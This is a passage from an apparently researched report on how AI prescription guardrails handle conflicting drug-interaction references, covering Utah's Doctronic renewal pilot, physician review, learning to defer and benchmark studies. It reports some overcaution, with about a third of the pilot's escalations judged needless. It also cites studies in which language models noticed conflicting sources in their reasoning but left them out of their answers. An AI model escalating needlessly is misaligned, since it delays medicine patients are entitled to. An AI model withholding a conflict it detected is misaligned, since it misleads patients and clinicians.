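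Adding every plausible interaction would produce too many warnings. Somogyi-Végh and colleagues' second list was about as long as the first, but Hungarian pharmacies dispensed its combinations 1.60 to 1.66 million times a year, roughly nine times as often as those on the first. Doctors often prescribe these pairs together deliberately, and harm is generally less frequent. A guardrail using both lists would issue about ten warnings for every one from the first list alone. The panel has to consider how common a pair is, as well as how dangerous it is, before adding it.

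### Pairs left off the list

A user may assume that a pair is safe because it triggers no alert. Daniel Malone, who led the panel behind one of the two lists that the Hungarian researchers used, worried about this. His panel had set out to find 10 to 15 important interactions and ended with 25. In *Compendia disagree on drug-drug interactions*, he said, "I don't want people to stop thinking about interactions" after learning the 25. He added that other interactions were important too and that the list would change.

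A pair can be missing from a consensus list for at least three reasons: the panel judged that it needed no alert, could not agree on it, or never considered it. The last group can be large. The Dutch panel did not assess 68 of the interactions in its hospitals' records, and it never saw pairs that the G-standard omitted. The Australian panel considered only pairs that MIMS rated severe. These panels could therefore correct a reference's excessive warnings but not its omissions.

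The guardrail could store a verdict for each drug pair (alert, no alert, unresolved or not assessed) and look up unresolved and unassessed pairs in a full reference. The five Dutch units with existing alerts did something similar when they kept their warnings for pairs the panel had not assessed. The four new units did not, so the same unassessed pair could trigger an alert in one hospital but not in another.

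This approach brings back some of the alerts that the list was meant to remove. If a builder checks every unassessed pair against a large reference and shows the results as warnings, the list will spare users few interruptions. The guardrail could instead interrupt the user only for listed pairs and let the user look up the reference's advice on the others.

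## Pass conflicts to a person

Under an escalation policy, the guardrail stops when its references conflict, and a doctor or pharmacist decides what to do for that patient.

### The case for asking a clinician

Suppose a patient who takes amiodarone, the heart-rhythm drug, asks an AI system to renew clopidogrel. Micromedex, Drugs.com and Lexicomp give conflicting advice on taking the two together. A fixed rule has to give every such patient the same answer. A strict rule denies some patients a drug that prevents clots, while a lenient one lets some take a combination that one set of editors thinks they should avoid. A clinician can ask why this patient takes each drug, at what dose and for how long, and whether another drug would do.

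Facts like these often determine whether a warning applies, as with the French flags that depended on dose or route and the Australian panel's rule for enoxaparin with warfarin. The danger of combining an ACE inhibitor with a potassium-retaining diuretic depends heavily on the patient's kidney function and potassium level, which a table of drug pairs doesn't include.

A conflict is also easy to detect, because software only has to compare two entries. If professional editors have read the literature and still disagree, the evidence may be thin or the right answer may vary between patients. Both are good reasons to ask a person. But editors also disagree because of differences in scale, licensing and update dates, which have nothing to do with the patient. And if every reference omits a dangerous drug pair, the guardrail will find no conflict to pass to a person.

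### What counts as a conflict

The workload depends mostly on how builders define a conflict. The 1,143 pairs from the anticoagulant study, which compared Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com, show how much the definition matters:

| Definition of a conflict | Pairs sent to a person | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in severity, including a missing entry | 1,104 | 97% |
| All three list the pair but give different severity ratings | 68 | 6% |
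| All three list the pair but give different categories of advice | 72 | 6% |
| All three list the pair, and one advises avoiding it while another advises no action | 2 to 17 | under 2% |

The last row is a range because the study's published totals don't show every combination of advice. The three references advised "no action" 18 times in all, and two of those were for the same pair (atorvastatin with dabigatran), so at most 17 pairs can qualify.

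The broadest definition would give any clinic too many conflicts to review. Drugs.com listed about ten interactions per prescription and Micromedex about six, so on average at least four pairs per prescription appeared in only one of them. At the Dutch panel's pace of five minutes per pair, a pharmacist would spend an average of at least 20 minutes on each prescription, or 43 hours on the study's 130 prescriptions.

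Ignoring every missing entry is risky too, since some of the worst gaps in the references are omissions. A compromise is to count a missing entry as a conflict only if another reference rates the pair severe. In the German data on multiple sclerosis, 896 pairs were in only one of the three references, and 70 of those were rated severe, so the compromise would cut the escalations for missing entries by 92%.

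When all the references list a drug pair, different advice is a better reason to send it to a clinician than different ratings. For example, the three references rate diclofenac with rivaroxaban differently, but all advise monitoring, so a clinician would have nothing to settle.

Builders can reduce the workload further by recording clinicians' decisions. If clinicians give the same answer about a pair for every patient, the guardrail can store that answer and apply it automatically, which in effect adds the pair to a local consensus list. Only pairs whose answer varies between patients need a person each time.

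### Escalation in Utah

The best-documented example of an AI system that passes prescriptions to a person is in Utah. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through Doctronic, a company whose AI system interviews the patient and decides whether to renew. The state waived some of its licensing rules so the company could test the system. The system can renew about 190 medicines, excluding controlled substances, but cannot start a new drug or change a dose. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes three further pilots in the state, from Legion, Nolla and August AI.

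The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025. The patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The system then checks the prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and other medicines. It must pass the case to a physician if:

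- Surescripts shows a more recent prescription, for example with a different dose
- the case falls outside established guidelines or is too complex
- the system detects "conflicting information"
- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

The agreement does not define "conflicting information", and its safety plan requires a drug interaction check but does not say which reference to use. According to Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait*, the system screens for interactions through First Databank and sends the patient to a physician if there is any flag.

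A check against one reference cannot detect a conflict between references. If First Databank has no entry for a pair, or has one that doesn't trigger a flag, the interaction screen passes the pair even if Micromedex and Lexicomp both list it as a combination to avoid. The system's own questions or a reviewing physician might still catch the problem. The screen could miss many such pairs, since First Databank produced far fewer alerts than Micromedex in Fung and colleagues' data, although both databases have since changed. Doctronic's policy is therefore to rely on one reference and escalate whatever it flags. To escalate conflicts as well, Doctronic would need at least one more reference.

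In a policy memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) recommended patient questions that would cover some of these gaps without another reference. The system would ask everyone who renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel about bleeding, recent or planned procedures, and whether they have recently started aspirin or a similar painkiller. A single "yes" would send the case to a physician. Lexicomp rates the interaction between apixaban and diclofenac as minor, while Micromedex rates it as major. With these questions, the case would reach a physician whatever First Databank's rating, if the patient had recently started diclofenac and said so. The memo also recommended dropping flecainide from the list of medicines.

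### How much the physicians review

Besides handling escalations, physicians check the renewals that the AI approves. The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Review by physicians |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts describe the phases differently. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The agreement sorts its medicines into about nine groups, so 250 in each would mean about 2,250 reviews before the system worked alone in all of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, not all of them.

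The number of reviews limits what the state can learn about rare dangers. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no dangerous interaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. After 1,250 clean reviews, it could be as high as 0.24%, or 24 dangerous renewals in every 10,000. From then on, at least nine in ten renewals would reach the pharmacy without a physician seeing them.

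### What happened to the requests

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's own physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. At those rates, about 87 of every 1,000 requests would be escalated unnecessarily, in the physicians' view.

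At these rates, escalations would make up most of the physicians' work in the final phase. They would check 5–10% of 720 renewals, or 36 to 72, compared with 280 escalated cases. According to the data sheet quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), escalated patients got a telehealth appointment with a person, which takes longer than reading a file. The state's office welcomed the overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

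Later figures are less encouraging. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published on October 22. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests patients made from January through September, or about a quarter. In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds.

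Nonalgorithmic does not explain what happened to the other 1,700 or more requests. Escalation probably accounts for only some of them, because even if the AI had escalated 28% of all 2,317 requests, that would be about 650, leaving more than 1,000 unexplained. Under the agreement, the system turns patients away if it cannot confirm who they are or read the label, and it cannot renew a medicine that is not on the list, which may explain some of the rest. Some patients may also have given up partway through, and physicians may have declined renewals that the AI recommended. The 72% and the "fewer than 600" may not conflict, because the five-month results may cover only requests that reached a clinical decision.

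Escalation helps a patient who then sees a physician and leaves with the right prescription, but a patient who abandons the request may go without medicine. The state's memo cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Judging escalation as a policy requires telling these outcomes apart, so the state would need to publish how many escalated patients saw a physician, how long they waited and whether they got their medicine.

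### The medical board's objection

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. In a letter with 11 signatories, it complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses and look for side effects and new interactions. Without that, patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

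The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that the AI had to escalate complex or conflicting cases, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department said medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it invited the board to examine the results.

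This reply answers the objection only for the first phase. The board's argument applies most strongly to the last phase, when most renewals would go out without anyone seeing them. The American College of Physicians (2026) made that point in June, when it urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. In early July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

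The state makes its better argument in its memo, where it compares the AI with ordinary practice instead of an ideal doctor. In many clinics, the covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests and gives each one limited review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. By that standard, a system that asks every patient about new medicines could be an improvement. But the state concedes in the memo that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the programme treats.

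Missing records also weaken the case for escalation, because a clinician can weigh kidney function only if a test result is available. A Surescripts record shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but according to the memo it may lack kidney and liver tests, potassium levels, blood pressure, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. The office considered requiring either access to the patient's full health record or a free telehealth visit. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these but still serve those who decline, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider whose records the company could request.

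The same problem affects the decision to escalate. In a commentary that Nonalgorithmic quotes, Jaiswal and colleagues write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If a patient forgets to mention an over-the-counter painkiller, neither First Databank nor a second reference can flag it.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

Escalation and review protect patients only if the reviewer looks carefully. The American College of Physicians warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much, but its letter includes no data on how often this happens.

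The Utah results are mildly reassuring. The first physician asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, for 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, so the physicians were not approving everything. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the renewal was fine. Overall, at least one of the two physicians agreed with the AI in 97% of cases.

The 97% overstates the agreement, because the published account describes a second review only for renewals that the first physician had questioned. That review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the first physician approved a dangerous renewal out of habit, nobody would have caught it. The physicians also worked from the information the AI had gathered, so they would probably miss any drug the AI's interview had missed.

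Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of how carefully physicians review its recommendations, because a physician who approved every one without reading it would agree 100% of the time. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a reasonable sign that the AI's judgements were ordinary, but the AI and the reviewers could still miss the same problems.

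The state could test the physicians' vigilance by adding invented cases with known dangerous interactions to the review queue and counting how many they stop. It could also have some physicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation. The state has started an independent evaluation, which Nonalgorithmic reports is using ten volunteer clinicians. Re-examining approved renewals as well as disputed ones would fill the largest gap in the current results.

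A guardrail that escalates conflicts between references can show the clinician the conflicting entries instead of a recommendation, so there is no single answer to approve by habit. But if the clinician receives 50 such conflicts a day and nearly all turn out to be harmless, they may start dismissing them by habit, as clinicians have done with ordinary interaction alerts.

### Learning when to defer

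Doctronic's agreement relies on triggers and thresholds set in advance. A developer can also train a system to decide when to hand over a case, a method called learning to defer. The system trains on past cases that include the AI's answer, a clinician's answer and the correct answer. It learns to estimate how likely the AI and the clinician are to be wrong about each new case, and it defers when the clinician's advantage is large enough to justify asking.

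Let *m* be the AI's chance of error on a case, *h* the clinician's chance of error, *L* the harm from an error and *c* the cost of asking, which includes the clinician's time and the patient's wait. The system should defer if:

*hL* + *c* < *mL*, or equivalently *m* − *h* > *c*/*L*

Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to an error and a loss of 4 to asking the clinician. The system then defers only if the clinician's error rate is at least 4 percentage points lower than the AI's. If the AI would be wrong 10% of the time and the clinician 3%, the difference is 7 points and the system defers. If the clinician is tired and would be wrong 8% of the time, the difference is only 2 points, so the system keeps the case even though the AI's risk of error is still 10%.

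This rule differs from escalating whenever the AI is unsure. If the AI and the clinician would each be wrong 30% of the time because neither knows the patient's kidney function, asking the clinician doesn't help, so the case stays with the AI. A drug check therefore needs another option, such as holding the renewal until the patient has a blood test.

The method also depends on having enough clinicians. If they can handle only 50 cases a day, the system should send them the 50 where their advantage over it is greatest, and it must decide the rest itself or make those patients wait. On a night with fewer staff, the threshold for escalation would be higher, even though the drugs are just as dangerous.

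The correct answer is the hardest requirement to meet. Few drug pairs have good evidence on how often patients come to harm, so developers would usually have to train the system on clinicians' opinions. Those opinions vary, as they did in the expert panels. In Utah, the second physician usually disagreed with the first about the need for more information, so a system trained on the first physician's decisions would escalate more often than one trained on the second's.

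Training on reviewers' decisions can also reinforce their habits. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overly cautious. Patients would wait less if those physicians were right. But if they were approving out of habit, the system would stop escalating some real problems, and its rate of agreement with physicians would still rise.

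### Could an AI model settle the conflict?

An AI model could take over some of the clinician's work by reading the evidence behind the conflicting entries. It could compare the studies, check the dates of both editions and apply what it finds to the patient's dose and test results. It could do this within minutes at any hour, and fatigue would not affect its work over many cases.

Many conflicts seem well suited to this. A model could detect that one reference rates an injection and the other a tablet, that one scale grades the outcome and the other the action, or that a newer edition has changed the rating. For digoxin with amiodarone, it could identify that "modify the therapy" and "lower the dose" may be the same advice. These are mostly questions about text, and the model could quote both passages so that a pharmacist could quickly check its reasoning.

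Real differences in judgement are harder to resolve. The BNF does not routinely publish the evidence behind its warnings, so a model often could not see why the editors chose a rating. For most pairs of drugs, the model would find case reports and pharmacological predictions but no good study of how many patients come to harm. Its verdict would then add another opinion to those of the references, with no editor accountable for it.

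In the 2025 NHS evaluation that *MDIA* cites, the model found every case with a medication problem but got all the problems and actions right in fewer than half, mainly because it overlooked the patient's circumstances. Escalation relies on a clinician to consider those circumstances. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can account for a circumstance missing from the record.

These results support using a model to sort conflicts rather than to make the final decision. It could dismiss conflicts that come from wording, scales or old editions, and send the rest to a clinician with both entries, the evidence it found and a list of the missing test results that would settle the conflict. Builders would still need clinicians to check a sample of the dismissed conflicts, because the patient would get no warning about a wrongly dismissed one, just as with a drug pair that no reference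 lists.

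## Show the disagreement to the user

The last of the five policies is to show the user the rating from each reference. If a guardrail resolves a conflict wrongly and shows only the result, neither the patient nor the clinician has a reason to question it.

### The case against a single verdict

A single rating implies more certainty than the sources support. For atorvastatin with dabigatran, a guardrail could show "major" or "minor", depending on its reference. Either rating alone omits the useful fact that professional editors disagree. A pharmacist who sees the conflicting entries knows to look further before stopping either drug.

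Dates and reasons help the pharmacist spot a conflict that comes only from an old edition or a different scale. The union rule and a ranking of sources throw this information away before anyone sees it.

Showing the disagreement also saves builders from having to decide which reference is right, and the patient from having to wait for a clinician. But builders need to limit what they show, just as they would limit escalations. A guardrail could show only conflicts over advice, plus any drug pair that one reference rates severe and another omits.

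### One pair, two messages

Suppose a patient takes digoxin and a doctor has just prescribed captopril. Shariff and colleagues published what eight references listed for this pair, which is enough to write a message for the pharmacist:

> References disagree about whether digoxin interacts with captopril. Five of eight list an interaction that raises digoxin levels. Two rate it severe, one moderate and two mild. The BNF and two others list no interaction. Micromedex, PEPID and Stockley's (2010 edition) advise measuring digoxin levels and reducing doses where possible. Medscape advises caution. Drugs.com also lists symptoms for the patient to report, such as nausea and disturbed vision. This comparison was published in 2021. The patient's record has no recent digoxin level or kidney test.

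The patient needs a different message:

> Please speak to your pharmacist before your first dose of captopril. Some drug guides warn that it can raise the amount of digoxin in your blood, but others do not list a problem. Your pharmacist can work out whether you need a blood test. Keep taking your digoxin as usual. If you feel sick or your eyesight changes, call your pharmacist or doctor before your next dose, because these can be signs of too much digoxin.

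The message to the patient leaves out the ratings because "severe" and "mild" come from different scales, and editors wrote the ratings for professionals. The message puts the action first but still mentions the disagreement. Otherwise, a patient might look up the pair in the BNF, which is free to read online, find nothing and decide that the warning was a mistake. A working system would use current entries and give the date of each one.

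### What language models do with conflicting sources

Ordinary software could fill in the pharmacist's message from database fields. Many AI systems instead give a language model several documents and ask it to write an answer. In experiments, the answer often doesn't reveal that the documents disagree.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFLICTS, a test of 458 questions, each with about nine web search results. Annotators labelled how the results for each question were related, and the researchers defined the right response for each label. A model should combine compatible answers, prefer current information to outdated information and ignore false claims. If opinions or research findings truly conflict, it should describe both sides neutrally.

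These labels fit drug references well. Some conflicts between the references are only apparent, while others, such as the one over combining amiodarone with clopidogrel, look like real differences of opinion.

With an ordinary prompt, the models responded in the right way to between 59% and 68% of the questions. The best was Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning:

| How the sources relate | Ordinary prompt | Model names the type of conflict first | Model is told the right type |
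|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Compatible answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

The model did worst where opinions or findings conflicted. The researchers read a sample of its failures and found answers that gave only one view or favored one heavily. Yet the search results supported 96% of the model's factual sentences, so checking citations would not have revealed the problem.

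Asking the model to name the type of conflict before answering doubled its score on real disagreements but slightly lowered its score on questions where the sources agreed. Some of its failures on those questions came from needless hedging, which in a drug check could mean reporting a disagreement that doesn't exist.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a test of 500 questions that can have more than one valid answer and where some of the documents are false or irrelevant. If asked when Michael Jordan was born, for example, a model should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and leave out a false date that the researchers planted. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6%, GPT-4o mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%. The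 researchers then gave each document to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate, which raised the scores to 34.4%, 28.0% and 26.4%.

They also ran a smaller experiment, more directly relevant to drug references, using 200 questions with two valid answers and no false documents. One answer always had one supporting document, and the other had between one and three. As the imbalance grew, Llama's score fell by up to 8%, which the researchers attribute to the model favouring the answer with more support. A model might likewise leave out a warning that only one reference gives. Agreement among references may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because some databases copy from others.

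The models in both tests are now old, but more recent ones have a similar problem. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) split answers into single claims and checked each against every source. They used 100 questions on which the sources disagreed, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. In answers from GPT-5.4 Mini, 51% of the claims were supported by one source and contradicted by another. The figure was 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. A model could lower its figure by writing claims that cover both sides, since a source that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it.

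Prompts that asked for balance changed these figures by less than two percentage points, and the strongest one made Qwen3-32B slightly worse. By contrast, Cattan and colleagues got a large gain by having the model name the type of conflict. The two teams used different models and measured different things, but the comparison suggests that builders should have the model name the type of conflict, not just ask it for balance.

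### Conflicts in health information

Medical versions of these tests show that the order of the documents can determine a model's answer. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) contains 920 examples, each with a health question and two web pages that give opposite answers, one of them correct. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", so the test shows which side a model picks but not whether it would report both. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested six small open models on the same questions.

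| Model | Study | No pages | Correct page first | Correct page second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 77.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Zhang and colleagues | 80.2% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 82.4% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | Han and colleagues | 83.4% | 78.5% | 71.3% |
| Average of six open models | Han and colleagues | 82.4% | 82.5% | 71.4% |

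Moving the correct page from first to second place lowered GPT-4o's score by 13 points. In Han and colleagues' study, reversing the page order changed 11% to 25% of each model's answers, and all six models did better with the correct page first. However, Meditron3-8B, a medical model, lost seven points in that study but none in Zhang and colleagues', although both studies used the same questions and pages.

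A guardrail's verdict might therefore depend on whether the model gets the Micromedex entry or the Lexicomp entry first. Builders can run the check in both orders. If the verdict changes, the model has not resolved the conflict, and the user should see both entries.

Han and colleagues also tested when a model should decline to answer. They trained a detector to predict which answers would be confident but wrong, then combined its score with the model's own confidence. On questions where the incorrect page came first, each model answered only the quarter that looked safest. Accuracy was on average 14 points higher with the combined score than with confidence alone. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has handled a conflict well.

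Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) come closer to drug interactions in *Contradictions in Context*. They wrote six standard questions about each of 1,476 Australian medicines, including one about taking it with other medicines. Five models answered using research abstracts, and the researchers compared the answers with official patient leaflets. The answers were less accurate when the abstracts contradicted each other. The leaflets are a single source, so an answer that reported a real disagreement could score lower.

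Other systems detect the conflict before the language model writes anything. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) does this for chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), whose guidelines contradict each other. For example, the English guideline rejects cognitive behavioural therapy as a primary treatment, but a German institute appraised the same trial differently than the English guideline did and reported a short-term benefit. Chen recorded four such conflicts by hand. When a question touches on one of them and the retrieved guidelines disagree, the software instructs the model to present both sides and name the sources.

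On questions about conflicting guidelines, the full system scored 92.5%, compared with 86.2% for a version without this kind of retrieval. Without the system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 89.4%, so the gain over a good model is small, and it may not be real because a small language model graded the answers. Three human raters scored answers from the whole test and gave ARCagent 93.6% and Grok-4.20, the model it is built on, 94.1%.

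The design would still suit drug references. Nobody could record thousands of conflicting pairs by hand, but software can compare ratings and advice automatically. ARCagent holds back passages about a conflict unless the question contains a phrase from a set list. Builders should change this, because a patient asking for a refill would rarely think to ask whether references disagree.

### Conflicts that models notice but don't mention

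A model may detect a conflict and still not tell the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that contradicted facts the models reliably knew. On multiple-choice questions, only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, noted it in their reasoning much more often than in their answers. Chat applications often hide that reasoning, so the user would not learn of the conflict.

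The researchers then gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a false document. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. When a document was written formally, they were also less clear about which statements came from it. Entries in drug references are both plausible and formal, so models may find it especially hard to flag problems in them and make clear which statements came from them.

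*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap for conflicting instructions. Models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of cases when asked directly, but in only 22% of ordinary answers. In another 36%, they mentioned some tension without making clear that the instructions were incompatible.

Neither study tested a conflict between two references, and Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, so better instructions might have helped. Still, both results suggest having the guardrail check for conflicts in a separate step, as a precaution, and add the result directly to the message so the model writing the answer can't leave it out.

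### How patients and clinicians might respond

These experiments measure what models write but not what people do after reading it. The policy fails if a clear, accurate message leads a patient to make a worse decision. Han and colleagues cite Carpenter and colleagues (2016) to support the concern that conflicting health information can disrupt decisions and reduce trust in recommendations.

Clinicians can use conflicting ratings when they have enough time and information. The Australian panel settled nearly all its alerts after seeing conflicting entries, but its members also had summaries of the literature and time for discussion. A prescriber with only a minute has neither, and may dismiss a message about disagreement as quickly as any other alert.

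Patients have fewer ways to judge the ratings. Someone who reads "avoid" beside "no action needed" might stop taking a medicine they need. Another might conclude that the experts know nothing and ignore the next warning, even one that every reference supports. Hiding the disagreement doesn't fully protect these patients, because they may get opposite advice from two AI systems with no explanation.

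A trial could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign patients to receive a single verdict, all the ratings or a plain message like the one for digoxin and captopril. They would measure what the patients understood, how much they trusted the advice, whether they contacted a pharmacist and whether they stopped a medicine on their own. Seeing the ratings might improve understanding but reduce trust, and lower trust would be appropriate if the evidence is weak. The most important outcome is what patients do with their medicines. The trial should also record how long clinicians spend on each message and whether they order the right test.

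### What American rules require

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the Cures Act's exemption for software that advises clinicians. The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced one issued on January 6.

The software must meet four conditions. The fourth is that it must be intended to let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). In practice, developers should explain their data sources, validation and limitations in plain language, according to the National Law Review.

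The fourth condition doesn't mention conflicting sources. A developer who knows that references disagree could reasonably treat the conflict as a limitation to disclose, but that is an interpretation. The exemption also doesn't require software to offer more than one answer. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the 2026 version more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation. A guardrail could therefore show a pharmacist one verdict and still qualify, if the pharmacist can examine the basis for it and the software meets the other conditions.

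The exemption covers only software for professionals. Decision support for patients and caregivers generally counts as a medical device, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation and ethics. So software that sends the pharmacist's message about digoxin and captopril might be exempt, while software that sends the patient's shorter message would generally have to meet device rules.

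### When the system misstates a source

Showing several sources makes an answer look well supported, which is dangerous if the system has misread one of them. OpenEvidence is an AI search tool for clinicians, and its maker claims that almost two thirds of American physicians actively use it. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the university found mistakes in the tool's dosing recommendations for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose. They also found that it answered a question about managing miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply.

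The second mistake is harder for a reader to catch because a link to a real study looks like evidence, and the reader would have to open the study to discover that it answers a different question. In a drug check, the equivalent would be using an entry for the wrong route of administration or a related drug. This could hide a real conflict between two references or suggest one that doesn't exist.

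Better systems still make such errors. DrugClaw had the highest score for faithful citations of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested, at 0.887 out of 1. Suppose a message shows entries from three references and each has an 11.3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is then:

1 − 0.887³ ≈ 0.30

This is only an illustration, since a low citation score doesn't always mean the system misstated a fact. But it shows how the risk grows as a message includes more sources.

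Builders can avoid much of the risk by having ordinary software, rather than a language model, copy each rating, date and piece of advice from the database into the message, with a link to the full entry. The model would write only the explanation, which the user could compare with the copied text. Copying doesn't help if the system looked up the wrong drug, so the message should also name the ingredients and routes of administration the system checked.

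### When nobody reads the message

An AI agent that renews prescriptions overnight may act before anyone reads its warnings. If one reference lists a drug combination as one to avoid and another lists it as needing no action, the agent can't follow both.

Agents are still unreliable when they have to complete tasks despite conflicting knowledge. *KC-Bench* (2026) tests this with three sets of tasks. In the set called Region, newer models raised the best success rate from 51% to 68%. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also a new model, completed only 18% of the Region tasks, compared with 65% of the retail tasks and 70% of the personal assistant tasks. A builder can't assume that an agent that handles conflicts well in one setting will do so in another.

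Whether a person can realistically review the advice also matters under the law. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider time pressure and the level of automation when it decides whether software meets the fourth condition. It would be hard to argue that an agent supports independent review if it sends a prescription before a clinician has read the entries.

Builders need a default action for each kind of conflict between references. The agent could hold the prescription if any reference advises against combining the two drugs, and continue if the references differ only on how closely to monitor the patient. It could also attach the conflicting entries to the prescription so the pharmacist sees them before handing over the medicine.

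## Comparing the policies on the same numbers

The five policies rest on different assumptions. The union rule makes sense if a missed interaction is far worse than a false alarm, and a short consensus list makes sense if false alarms are nearly as bad. Treating agreement between references as strong evidence makes sense only if their errors are independent. Looking for the most accurate reference makes more sense if ratings are matters of fact than if they are judgements. The best policy also depends on who acts on the result, since a pharmacist can question a warning that a patient might just obey.

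### When a flag is worth raising

Let *p* be the chance that a combination would harm the patient, *H* the cost of missing it and *C* the cost of a false alarm. A guardrail that stays silent risks an average loss of *pH*. One that flags the pair risks an average loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. It should therefore flag the pair when:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

The threshold for flagging a pair depends only on how many times worse a missed interaction is than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, the guardrail should flag any pair with more than a 1% chance of harm. A severity rating mostly helps to estimate *H*, the harm from a missed interaction, and an evidence rating helps to estimate *p*, the chance of harm.

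Doctors have a similar rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) extends that rule to include how well the treatment works and how the patient weighs its harms against those of the disease. Similarly, a warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it. If readers act on a share *a* of warnings, the warning rule becomes *apH* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Clinicians override most interaction alerts, by some counts about nine in ten. If none of those overridden alerts had any effect, *a* would be 0.1, and *H* would have to be ten times as large to justify the same warning.

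Studies of alerts give a rough idea of *p*. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. At that rate, an alert is worth showing if a missed problem is worse than ten false alarms. The chance of harm was probably lower, because a problem can justify action without leading to harm.

An average can also hide large differences between alerts. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) used an expert panel's estimates to calculate that electronic prescribing alerts in Massachusetts prevented one adverse drug event for every 331 alerts. About 10% of the alerts accounted for 60% of the benefit, which works out to about 55 alerts per event prevented in that group and 745 in the rest.

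### A worked example

Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 pairs, of which 20 would harm the patient. Each of three references flags 70% of the harmful pairs and 10% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. All these figures are assumed.

The union rule misses a harmful pair only if all three references miss it, which has a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027. It avoids a false alarm only if none of the three flags a harmless pair, which has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729. The same kind of calculation gives the other rows:

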